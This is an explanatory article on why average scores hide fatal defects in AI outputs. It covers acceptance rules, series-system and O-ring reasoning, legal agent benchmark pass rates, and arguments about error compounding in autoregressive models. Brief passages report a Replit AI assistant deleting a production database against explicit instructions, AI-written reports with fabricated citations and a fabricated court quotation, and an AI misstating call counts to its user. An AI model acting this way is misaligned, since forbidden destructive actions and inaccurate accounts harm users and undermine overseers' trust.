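# Measuring reliability when one local defect ruins an otherwise good AI output

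## What it means for one defect to ruin an output

Evaluators usually report the quality of an AI system's work as an average, such as the share of questions answered correctly or marking criteria met. For some kinds of work, the average is a poor guide to whether the result is usable, because one error in the wrong place ruins the rest. Engineers, factory inspectors and translators worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

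Suppose a company is considering buying a smaller firm whose revenue comes mostly from one supply contract. It has an AI system read the firm's papers and write a deal memo, a short document that the board will use to set a price. The memo makes 60 factual claims, and 59 are correct. The other gives the contract's end date as 31 March 2029, but the contract ends on 31 March 2027. Marked claim by claim, the memo scores 59/60, or 98.3%. Nobody who knew about the error would send the memo, because the board would pay for two years of revenue that the contract does not secure.

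The *output* is the whole work handed over for use, here the memo. It could also be a change to a program, an image, or whatever an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) leaves when it finishes. A *unit* is a part of the output that can be scored on its own, here a single claim. A *defect* is a fault in one identifiable place, and a *fatal defect* is one that alone makes the output unfit for its purpose until someone repairs it. The *average score* is the mean of the unit scores. The *whole-output pass rate* is the share of outputs that people can use as delivered. Measuring it requires an *acceptance rule*, the conditions an output must meet to count as usable. One such rule is "no false claims", and a looser one is "no false date, party or sum of money, and at most two slips elsewhere". Under the looser rule, a memo with a misspelt street name passes, but the memo with the wrong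 termination date still fails.

Suppose the company adopts the strict rule and orders ten memos of 60 claims each. If every memo contains one false claim, the average score is 98.3% and the pass rate is zero. If nine memos are flawless and the tenth contains ten false claims, the average score is still 98.3%, but the pass rate is 90%. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a manual since cancelled, let inspectors of military supplies express the faults in a batch as either "defects per hundred units" or "percent defective". A "unit" in the manual is a whole article, so it corresponds to a whole output. Both sets of memos have 100 defects per hundred units, but the first set is 100% defective and the second is 10% defective.

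### Fatal for what use

Whether a defect ruins an output depends on what the output is for. If the company had only wanted to brainstorm a list of firms it might buy and why, a contract date that was wrong by two years would do no harm, since someone would check it before relying on it. In a draft of the contract itself, the same error would change what the parties owe each other.

Quality standards differ on whether a fault must relate to use to count as a defect. The Department of Defense counted any departure from requirements as a defect, then classified defects by consequence: critical ones are likely to endanger people or to stop something like a ship or an aircraft from doing its job, major ones are likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability, and minor ones have little bearing on use. ERA's *Defect*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces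 the 2015 definition from the international standards body ISO, under which a fault is a defect only if it relates to "an intended or specified use". A note to the entry warns that the distinction matters in product liability. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced that edition. For AI outputs, the Department of Defense's broader definition is more convenient because a grader can record a fault first and assess its consequences afterwards.

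Translators have gone furthest in defining when one error ruins a text. Many of them mark errors with a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail. MQM defines a critical error as one that makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. In many systems, a single critical error fails the translation automatically. The European Parliament defines critical errors in much the same way and counts each one as thirty minor errors. According to the MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage*, the same type of error may be critical in one translation project and minor in another, so a project manager has to fit the marking scheme to the job. Transius, the University of Geneva's centre for legal and institutional translation,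 gives the example of a punctuation error, which can be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect in another.

Acceptance rules also depend on how the text will be used. In an illustration from Lommel and colleagues, a client for legal translation might require a score of 99.5 out of 100, while a client for technical help written by users for other users might accept 97.2. On the framework's usual scale, a critical error costs 25 points per thousand words. A thousand-word help text with one critical error and no other errors would score 97.5 and pass, which is presumably one reason so many systems automatically fail any text with a critical error.

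This is why a figure like 98.3% is hard to interpret on its own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. For the memo system, failure might mean any false date, party or sum; the conditions might be supply contracts in English; and the evidence would be a set of memos checked against the contracts. If the company later uses the system on leases in Portuguese, the old evidence no longer covers that use.

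### Four properties of a defect

Two defects can be equally fatal and still call for quite different treatment.

Faults differ in whether they are local or spread out. The termination date is a local fault, since a reviewer can circle it and repair the memo by changing one digit. A memo that is vague from start to finish is weak throughout rather than good with one defect, and an average score will probably register that weakness well enough. The distinction is less clear when other parts of the output depend on the faulty one. If the system had also used the 2029 date to work out a notice deadline and a revenue forecast, one misreading would have put false claims in three places.

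A defect can also be visible or silent. Anyone who opens the memo will notice a table that runs off the page. The wrong date is silent because 2029 looks as plausible as 2027 to a reader without the contract at hand. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a court. These look real until somebody tries to find the originals. The same researchers describe a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. Whether a defect is silent depends partly on the reader, since the lawyer who negotiated the supply contract would spot the wrong year at once.

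Defects also differ in how much work they take to repair once someone has found them. Correcting the date in the memo takes a few seconds, but fixing a program whose author chose the wrong way to store its data may mean redoing most of the original work. The effort of finding a defect is separate from the effort of repairing it, though people easily confuse the two. Checking the memo may take an afternoon if the reviewer has to compare all 60 claims with the source documents.

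Finally, the consequences of acting on a defect may or may not be reversible. A correcting email is enough until the board acts, but once it has signed the purchase, the money is gone. An agent's output is itself an action, so an error can have consequences immediately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy alone does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. It cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Pan and colleagues treat recoverability as a separate dimension of reliability, and ask whether people can detect a failure, stop it, reverse it or contain it.

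These properties vary independently. A payment to the wrong account may be obvious within minutes and still be impossible to recover. The wrong termination date is local, silent and easy to fix until the day of signing, when it becomes irreversible. Nearly all the effort of avoiding the harm therefore goes into noticing the error in time.

### Two meanings of reliability

People who call a memo-writing system reliable may mean that its memos contain no fatal defect from the first claim to the sixtieth. Or they may mean that the system succeeds every time they give it the same job. A system can have either quality without the other.

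Suppose the company runs the system ten times on the same contract. If the system misreads the termination clause in the same way on every run, its behaviour is repeatable, but all ten memos are useless. If it reads the clause correctly nine times and wrongly once, nine memos are fit to send, but a board that receives only one memo cannot know whether it got one of the nine.

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability separately from success rate. For each task they take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over tasks. In ten runs, nine successes give 0.64, five give 0, and either ten or none give 1. They deliberately score consistent failure as highly as consistent success because they want a measure of reliability that does not simply repeat how capable the system is, but this means the consistency figure should be read alongside the success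 rate. The measure that Pan and colleagues favour combines consistency and success by recording how often all of *k* repeated trials succeed, and it counts a trial as a success only if it also leaves no unwanted side effects.

Which meaning matters depends on the user. A board that wants one memo, and has a lawyer to check it, can tolerate a system that varies from run to run. A business that lets an agent handle the same kind of refund thousands of times a week without review needs each result to be sound and the agent to succeed consistently.

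### Series systems, spare parts and O-rings

In reliability engineering, a *series system* fails as soon as any part fails. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this model in its online handbook. The idea goes back at least to the Second World War. A US military handbook available from NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, traces it to the engineers of the German V-1 missile, who multiplied the parts' chances of survival to get the chance for the whole missile. That multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently. Pan and colleagues warn against applying it to groups of AI agents without evidence, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

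By contrast, some systems have spare parts, and NIST lists several ways to arrange them. In a parallel system, the other parts keep working when one fails. In a standby system, a spare stays switched off until it has to replace a failed part. In an "r out of n" system, at least *r* of *n* identical parts have to work. Written work has rough equivalents for some of these. A brainstorm of twenty ideas succeeds if one of them is good, so it behaves like a parallel system. An argument that offers eight reasons, any five of which would persuade, is closer to "r out of n". Under the board's acceptance rule, the deal memo is a series system for its dates, parties and sums, so more correct claims about the firm's history will not make up for the wrong date.

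Stating the termination date twice in the memo wouldn't help either. If both statements come from the same misreading, both are wrong. If they disagree, the reader knows there is an error but still has to open the contract to find out which date is right. A useful check has to come from a separate reading of the contract, for instance by a second person who hasn't seen the memo.

Economists know the series system through Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold on the day of its launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer models production as *n* tasks, all of which must succeed for the product to have its full value. Expected output is

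E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where *k* is capital, α governs how strongly output responds to capital, *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that is expected to survive one worker's performance of a task. Because the *q*s multiply, a firm cannot make up for quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

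Kremer's *q* is an average, so it can be the same for workers who make very different mistakes. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, one who always leaves the product at 95% of its value, or one who half the time makes a mistake that reduces its value by a tenth. An economist interested in expected output can treat these workers as identical, but their customers could not, and only the first worker produces fatal defects.

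Because of the multiplication, the value of doing one task better depends on how well the others go. Correcting the termination date is worth nearly the whole value of the memo if the other 59 claims are right, and next to nothing if a second fatal defect remains. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the same reasoning to partly automated jobs. The worker puts the time saved into the remaining tasks, which become more valuable, so forecasts that average the exposure of separate tasks to automation overstate how much labour machines will displace. The economic counterpart of the system with spares is the "foolproof" job in Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, where two mediocre workers provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker.

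Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before anyone builds on it. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Errors at a late stage destroy more valuable material, so in Kremer's model the most skilled workers do the late stages. For the deal memo, the equivalent would be to check the contract dates before using them in a valuation.

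Many outputs lie somewhere between the series system and the system with spares, because readers correct some errors themselves. They read past a typing mistake, and they would check the contract if a memo gave the termination date as 31 February. Some defects lower an output's value without destroying it. In another of Kremer's examples, garments with slight flaws sell at half price. The number of errors people tolerate also does not grow in proportion to length. Lommel and colleagues quote a very large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but would fail a seven-page sample at three or four such errors rather than seven.

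How well readers can correct errors depends on what they already know. The board asked for the memo because it had not read the contract, so it cannot correct a wrong termination date.

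## How small error rates add up to failed outputs

Suppose the deal-memo system gets each claim right with probability 59/60, and errors in different claims are independent. The chance that a 60-claim memo contains no false claim is then (59/60)^60, or about 36%. The average score is still 98.3%, but nearly two-thirds of memos contain at least one error.

For an output of *n* units, each correct with probability *p* independently of the others,

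P(flawless) = pⁿ ≈ exp(−n(1 − p)).

The approximation works when errors are rare, because the logarithm of *p* is then close to −(1 − *p*). It is useful because *n*(1 − *p*) is the expected number of errors in one output. An output with one expected error is flawless about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 units that are each 99% reliable or 1,000 units that are each 99.9% reliable.

| Units in the output | Flawless if p = 0.99 | Flawless if p = 0.999 |
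|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 54.7% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

A buyer can also use the formula to find the error rate that a reliability target requires. For 95% of 60-claim memos to be flawless, the system can get at most about one claim in 1,170 wrong.

The acceptance rule determines which units to count. Suppose only 12 of the 60 claims are dates, parties or sums of money, and only those can ruin the memo. The exponent then falls from 60 to 12, and the chance of a usable memo rises from 36% to 82%, even though the system hasn't changed.

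### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Errors in real outputs are seldom independent. A benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, shows roughly how far off the formula can be, because evaluators have published both unit scores and whole-output pass rates for many models.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Experts wrote more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria for them, an average of 60 per task. In each task, an agent gets an instruction of about 50 words, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant. It has to produce a finished piece of legal work. In one task, a fictional software company is the target of a $458 million takeover. The agent has to find the provisions in the company's contracts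 that a change of ownership would trigger, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents.

Harvey counts a task as complete only if it meets every criterion, a rule it calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the economics of the deal or force the lawyers to redo the analysis. Bob Ambrogi of the legal technology site LawNext points out that a market participant built this benchmark and its own team chose what counts as good legal work. A different team might have made some of the criteria optional, which would raise every pass rate.

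Harvey keeps another 120 tasks private for scoring models. The average of 60 criteria comes from the public tasks, so it is not quite the right exponent for the private ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports that the private tasks have 44 to 90 criteria each, with a median of 55.

*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard from another evaluation company, Vals AI, shows how 44 models did on the private tasks as of 19 November 2026. Two AI judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark every criterion. Vals AI calculates the share of tasks that each judge passes in full, then averages the two shares. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, and it met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks.

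With 60 independent criteria, a model that meets 96.3% of them should complete about 10% of tasks. With 55 it should complete about 13%. The observed rate is more than twice that, and differences in the length of the marking schemes cannot explain it, because even if every task had only 44 criteria the formula would give 19%. The observed rate is what one would expect from about 35 independent criteria. The same calculation gives similar answers for the other seven models that Vals AI sets out side by side:

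| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Prediction from 55 independent criteria | Independent criteria that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 11% | 37 |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 11% | 35 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 9% | 35 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 8% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 7% | 34 |
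| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 5% | 33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 5% | 33 |

So the missed criteria are concentrated in fewer tasks than they would be by chance. Models from several companies show much the same pattern, so the cause probably lies more in the tasks and their marking schemes than in any one model. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) reports an earlier run, with different software and a single judge, that also suggests this clustering. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of criteria and completed 14.2% of tasks, whereas 55 independent criteria per task would predict less than 3%. Thirteen of the 28 models in that run completed no tasks, though most of the 28 met a majority of the criteria.

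The two measures can also rank models differently. Qwen 4 Max met slightly more criteria than Muse Ember (95.69% against 95.55%), but Muse Ember completed more tasks (25.0% against 21.25%). With only 120 tasks, these results can't show whether Muse Ember's errors are more concentrated. Each completion rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, since √(0.25 × 0.75 / 120) ≈ 0.04, and the gap between the models is only four or five tasks. Even a task-by-task comparison would be unlikely to show which model is better at completing tasks. Qwen 4 Max's lead in criteria is no more certain, at about nine criteria out of some 6,600.

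Mistakes in the benchmark also matter far more under all-pass grading. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set that no agent could have met, and replaced a source document that did not match its task. The 17 criteria were about a quarter of one percent of the total, so they barely affected the average. But if each belonged to a different task, a perfect agent could have completed only 103 of the 120 tasks, or 86%. A judge that wrongly fails an agent on a valid criterion has the same kind of effect.

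The formula also leaves out defects that no criterion covers. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a later version that the company built with Harvey, adds a check for hallucinations, such as case facts with no basis in the documents. One material hallucination sets the task's score to zero. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and completed only 8.9% of tasks. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and it came first by completing 20.8% of tasks.

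Because the formula raises unit accuracy to a power, modest improvements in accuracy can raise the pass rate substantially. In May, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), which published Harvey's first scores, reported that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks. Six months later, Gemini 4 Argon reached 27.1% on the Vals AI board, although changes to the software and the corrected criteria may account for part of the rise. If failures keep clustering as they do now, halving Gemini 4 Argon's error rate on criteria, from 3.7% to 1.85%, would raise its completion rate to about 52%, and completing 90% of tasks would require meeting about 99.7% of criteria.

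### Why failures cluster

One reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model meets 98.8% of criteria on half of the tasks and 93.8% on the other half, which averages 96.3%. With 55 independent criteria per task, it would complete 51% of the easier tasks and 3% of the harder ones, or 27% overall. The overall figure matches Gemini 4 Argon's actual result, even though the example assumes no connection between errors within a task. Because the curve *p*ⁿ bends upwards, the mean of *p*ⁿ over tasks of varying difficulty is always greater than the mean *p* raised to the power *n*.

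Difficulty appears to vary between areas of law. Vals AI found that agents completed 30.5% of the tasks in energy and natural resources, compared with about 12% of tasks overall, averaged across all the models on its leaderboard. But each practice area has only five private tasks, so a couple of easy ones could produce a difference that large.

The other reason is that several errors in one output can come from the same mistake. In the takeover task, Harvey's designers split each of the nine planted issues into four to nine criteria, covering the underlying facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks one clause is likely to fail all the criteria for that issue. If the 57 criteria were independent, a model with 96.3% accuracy would complete the task 12% of the time. If each issue passed or failed as a block, there would be only nine chances to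 fail, and the model would complete the task 71% of the time. The misread date in the deal memo could spoil three claims in the same way.

Either explanation could produce the whole effect, so the two published percentages for each model are not enough to tell them apart. Repeated runs of the same tasks would help. A model should do badly on a hard task in most runs, whereas criteria that fail because of a single oversight should fail together in some runs and pass together in others.

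When the error rate per unit is fixed, positive correlation of either kind makes flawless outputs more common, although people often say that errors in long outputs "compound", which suggests the opposite. The total number of errors stays the same, so when more of them fall in the same outputs, more of the other outputs have none. In the earlier example of ten memos, the same ten false claims gave a pass rate of zero when each memo contained one and 90% when a single memo contained them all. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of a flawless output is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, and at most *p*. For Gemini 4 Argon, those limits are 0% and 96.3%.

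Failures that tend to occur together make a system with spares less reliable and a series system more reliable. A backup helps less if two backup agents tend to fail together, whereas a memo is more likely to be entirely right than the formula predicts if two of its claims tend to be wrong together.

When one mistake causes others, the later mistakes lower the average score but don't change the chance of a flawless output, because the first mistake had already spoiled it. To get the exact probability of a flawless output, multiply together the chances of avoiding a mistake at each point, given that everything before it was correct. This calculation doesn't assume that mistakes are independent.

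### Statements about an AI-written program

Legal memos have dozens of criteria, but small error rates also matter in much shorter outputs. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studies a 21,000-line Python program that Anthropic's Claude models wrote in full, including its tests, over several weeks. The program works out the structure of messages that Apple's software sends and stores. Leith gave the models 678 instructions and afterwards checked what they had told him.

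Leith used a language model to split the responses into 9,967 statements and kept the 6,818 that a reader would likely notice, such as those in concluding paragraphs and summary tables. Two AI models from competing companies then judged about 3,900 of these against the code, the project's history and the session transcripts. Leith checked 400 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

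Just under 6% of the plain factual statements were wrong, as were about one in ten explanations of how the code worked or why something had failed. Together, these kinds of statement had an error rate between 6% and 7%, and between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one error, depending on which model judged them. Around 8% of responses contained two or more. When Leith also counted proposals for changing the design, the share of responses with an error rose to 29.5%, but some of those "errors" were proposals the user had chosen not to adopt.

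The simple formula comes fairly close in this case. If the scored statements were spread evenly over the 678 responses, each response would have a little under five, and independent errors would affect about 27% of responses. The observed 23% is somewhat lower, but this is weak evidence that errors cluster, because responses vary in length and longer ones tend to contain more of the errors. The true share of responses with an error is probably higher than 23%, since Leith scored only part of what each response might contain.

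Few of these errors would be fatal in the sense of the deal memo. In one, the AI told the user that the program called certain functions "millions of times", though it had counted the calls half a minute earlier and no function had reached 300,000. This would matter little to a user who wanted a rough idea of which functions were busiest, but someone who relied on the number to decide what to optimise might waste a day.

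### The argument that long text is doomed

Language models of the usual kind are *autoregressive*: they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this made them unreliable in principle. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said that such models drift away from the correct answer exponentially and predicted that they would soon be obsolete. A slide in LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the formula. If *e* is the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, then

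P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

for an answer of *n* tokens. The slide adds that nothing short of a major redesign can fix this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

This is the formula for independent units again, with tokens in place of claims. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and about every 700 if *e* is 0.1%. A memo of several pages would have almost no chance of being correct at either rate. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three of its assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun has conceded part of this, describing independence as a strong assumption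 in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

The argument holds even if errors are related, because the probabilities multiply exactly when *e* is defined as the chance of leaving the set of correct answers at a given token, having stayed inside it until then. Its weaker assumption is that *e* stays above some fixed level as the text grows. If *e* shrinks fast enough that the sum of its values across all tokens stays below some limit, the chance of a correct answer settles above zero however long the text becomes.

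In the July run of the legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 generated about 117,000 tokens per task and completed 14.2% of tasks. Under LeCun's formula, *e* would have to be roughly one irrecoverable error per 60,000 tokens to produce that result. At a rate of 1%, no model would have completed a task. Many of those tokens were reasoning and drafts that never reached the finished document, so the model could correct mistakes in them. The low implied rate could therefore mean that errors are very rare or that the model repairs many of them.

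### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a uniform error rate. They divide tokens into two groups. *Key tokens* depend on distant context or on general knowledge, and include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. In the deal memo, the 2027 in the termination date would be one. Grammar, stock phrases and the text already on the page largely determine the rest. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, their model gives

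P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is a much lower rate on the others, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. In that case the second factor stays close to one, and reliability depends almost entirely on how fast *k* grows with the length of the text.

They describe three possible regimes. The number of key tokens might grow with the logarithm of length, or with a fractional power of length such as its square root, or it might stop growing once the text has established the main facts. A text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens, an error rate of 1% on each, and no errors elsewhere has a 40% chance of being correct. The table shows how that chance changes when the text becomes a hundred times longer. Its first row shows an additional case, in which key tokens remain a constant share of the text.

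| Growth in the number of key tokens | Type of decay | Chance correct at 1,000 tokens | Chance correct at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | Exponential | 40% | Effectively zero |
| With the square root of length | Stretched exponential | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | Power law | 40% | 22% |
| Stops growing | Constant | 40% | 40% |

A text with 90 risky tokens and 910 safe ones has about the same chance of being correct as one whose 1,000 tokens all carry the average risk, so splitting tokens into two groups does not by itself raise that chance. Differences in difficulty raise the pass rate only when they are between tasks rather than within a single output. The two-rate model departs from LeCun's conclusion only if the share of risky tokens falls as the text gets longer.

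The evidence that *k* rises more slowly than output length is thin. In the best measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If that share holds at every length, the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower than if every token carried the same 1% risk. Arbuzov and colleagues argue for a slower rise partly on the grounds that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They also point to a system that discarded 99% of its stored context and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. That experiment shows that a model can often do without most of what it has read, but not that a longer memo contains few additional facts to get wrong. A contract summary with twice as many clauses, for example, has roughly twice as many dates and sums to get wrong.

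The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured *k*, e_key and e_non together on a single benchmark, so it presents the three regimes as arguments from supporting evidence, not as curves fitted to data. The assumption about non-key tokens also needs testing, because in a text of 100,000 tokens, even one error per 100,000 non-key tokens would cut the chance of a correct result by almost two thirds.

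Their account of what happens after a mistake is more persuasive. Most slips, such as a clumsy synonym, don't affect what follows. But a wrong key token can commit the model to a false premise, and the later text then builds on it, fluent but wrong throughout. These errors cluster because they share a cause, as they do in the legal tasks. They argue that such mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next, which would explain why taking the majority answer from several attempts raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. Voting helps much less when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

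Miranda instead proposes a model in which a system that goes off track can recover. If it goes off track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that chance is 91%, even for very long outputs. He suggests testing whether this curve or LeCun's fits the success rates of systems with a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, but he has not yet reported results.

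Even if the system gets back on track after making an error in a document, it still has to go back and correct the error. If the memo gives the wrong termination date on page three, the board has the wrong date even if every later page is sound. The system usually needs something to reveal the mistake, and in the program that Leith studied, the tests did this. The AI wrote code and ran the tests on 105 occasions. Fifteen of these involved a real error, and the AI corrected all 15 before saving the work to the project's permanent history. Eight of the errors were in the tests themselves, four were in the program's logic, and three were existing tests that the AI had failed to update after a correct change.

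Legal agents have no comparable tests, but they can reread their drafts against the documents. In Harvey's first results, Grupen and colleagues found that runs where the agent checked its draft and revised it scored 1.5 points higher on all-pass grading, while runs with no review after drafting scored 1.2 points lower. Those are large differences when the best model completes 7.1% of tasks. But the agents chose whether to revise, so some of the benefit may reflect stronger models or easier tasks.

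## Averages, gates and scores set by the worst part

When one of an output's *n* units loses its whole score, the mean drops by 1/*n*. One false claim lowers the score of a 60-claim memo by 1.7 percentage points and that of a 600-claim report by 0.17, even though a wrong termination date, for example, does the same damage in both. An evaluator who rounds to the nearest percentage point would give the report 100% if its other claims were correct. The drop is smaller if the unit loses only part of its score.

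### Perplexity

The same dilution affects *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Researchers compute it from the probability that the model gave to each of the text's *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and lower is better. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If it instead gives one token in a 1,000-token text a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises to 2.012. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it rises to 2.0001. Because of the logarithm, the badly predicted token contributes about ten times as much as an ordinary one, but dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, makes its effect small in a long text.

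Developers used to cite low perplexity on long texts as evidence that their models could use a long context. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first tested that inference on a retrieval task in which a model has to find one number in a very long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it.

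Ordinary text has no such labelled answer, so they looked for key tokens by having a model predict each token twice, once from the full text and once from only the most recent part. A token counts as key if the full text raises its probability at least about sevenfold, to at least about 14%. The 14% minimum excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any context. Fewer than 10% of tokens in a set of government reports depended on the long context to that degree, and the 9% that Arbuzov and colleagues cite comes from this result.

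Fang and colleagues then compared various models' perplexity on the reports with their scores on three long-context benchmarks. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1, since low perplexity should go with high scores. The correlations were −0.18, 0.24 and 0.27 for plain perplexity, but −0.96, −0.90 and −0.90 for perplexity on the key tokens alone. When they gave key tokens extra weight but kept the other tokens in the average, the correlations weakened to between −0.19 and −0.43, so even a weighted average lost most of the information.

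Which tokens are key depends on the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied the same measure to short passages of written reasoning, where it did worse than plain perplexity, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62 compared with 0.82 for perplexity.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging can make an error's effect on the score arbitrarily small. They study models copying strings of zeros and ones. For a wide class of language models, if a model copies some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity approaches zero, the perfect score, as the strings get longer. They tested this with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew, the models became almost certain to get the final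 digit wrong, yet the two perplexities converged. The proof depends almost entirely on the averaging, though Veličković and colleagues think perplexity has other faults.

### Exact match and edit distance

Strict scores can also mislead. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines reports that certain abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Many of those reports used *exact match*, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. An alternative is *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If errors are independent and each token has probability *p* of being right, the expected exact match score for an answer of *L* tokens is *p*ᴸ, the same formula as for flawless outputs, while the expected edit distance is about *L*(1 − *p*).

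For a five-digit answer, raising the per-digit accuracy *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises the exact-match rate from 3% to 33% and then to 77%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 and then to 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers from four sizes of GPT-3 by exact match and by edit distance. The ability to produce longer answers seemed to arrive abruptly under exact match but improved steadily under edit distance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either exact match or an equally abrupt score for multiple-choice questions. Some of the abruptness came from small test sets, since with more questions even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

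This is a good reason to track progress with a gradual score, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes that objection using a test in which models unscramble words. Edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match, which is probably what people ultimately care about. Knowing the average number of wrong letters therefore isn't enough to work out how many words are right.

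### Two memos with the same average

Many scores fall between a plain average and exact match. To compare them, take two versions of the deal memo, each with five sections that a grader scores from 0 to 1. Memo A gets 0.95 for each of its sections on the company's history, products, staff and finances, but 0.2 for the section on the supply contract, which gives the wrong end date. Memo B gets 0.8 for every section, because each leaves out something useful but contains nothing false. Both memos average 0.8.

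| Score | How to compute it | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | lowest s | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0.16 | 0.33 |
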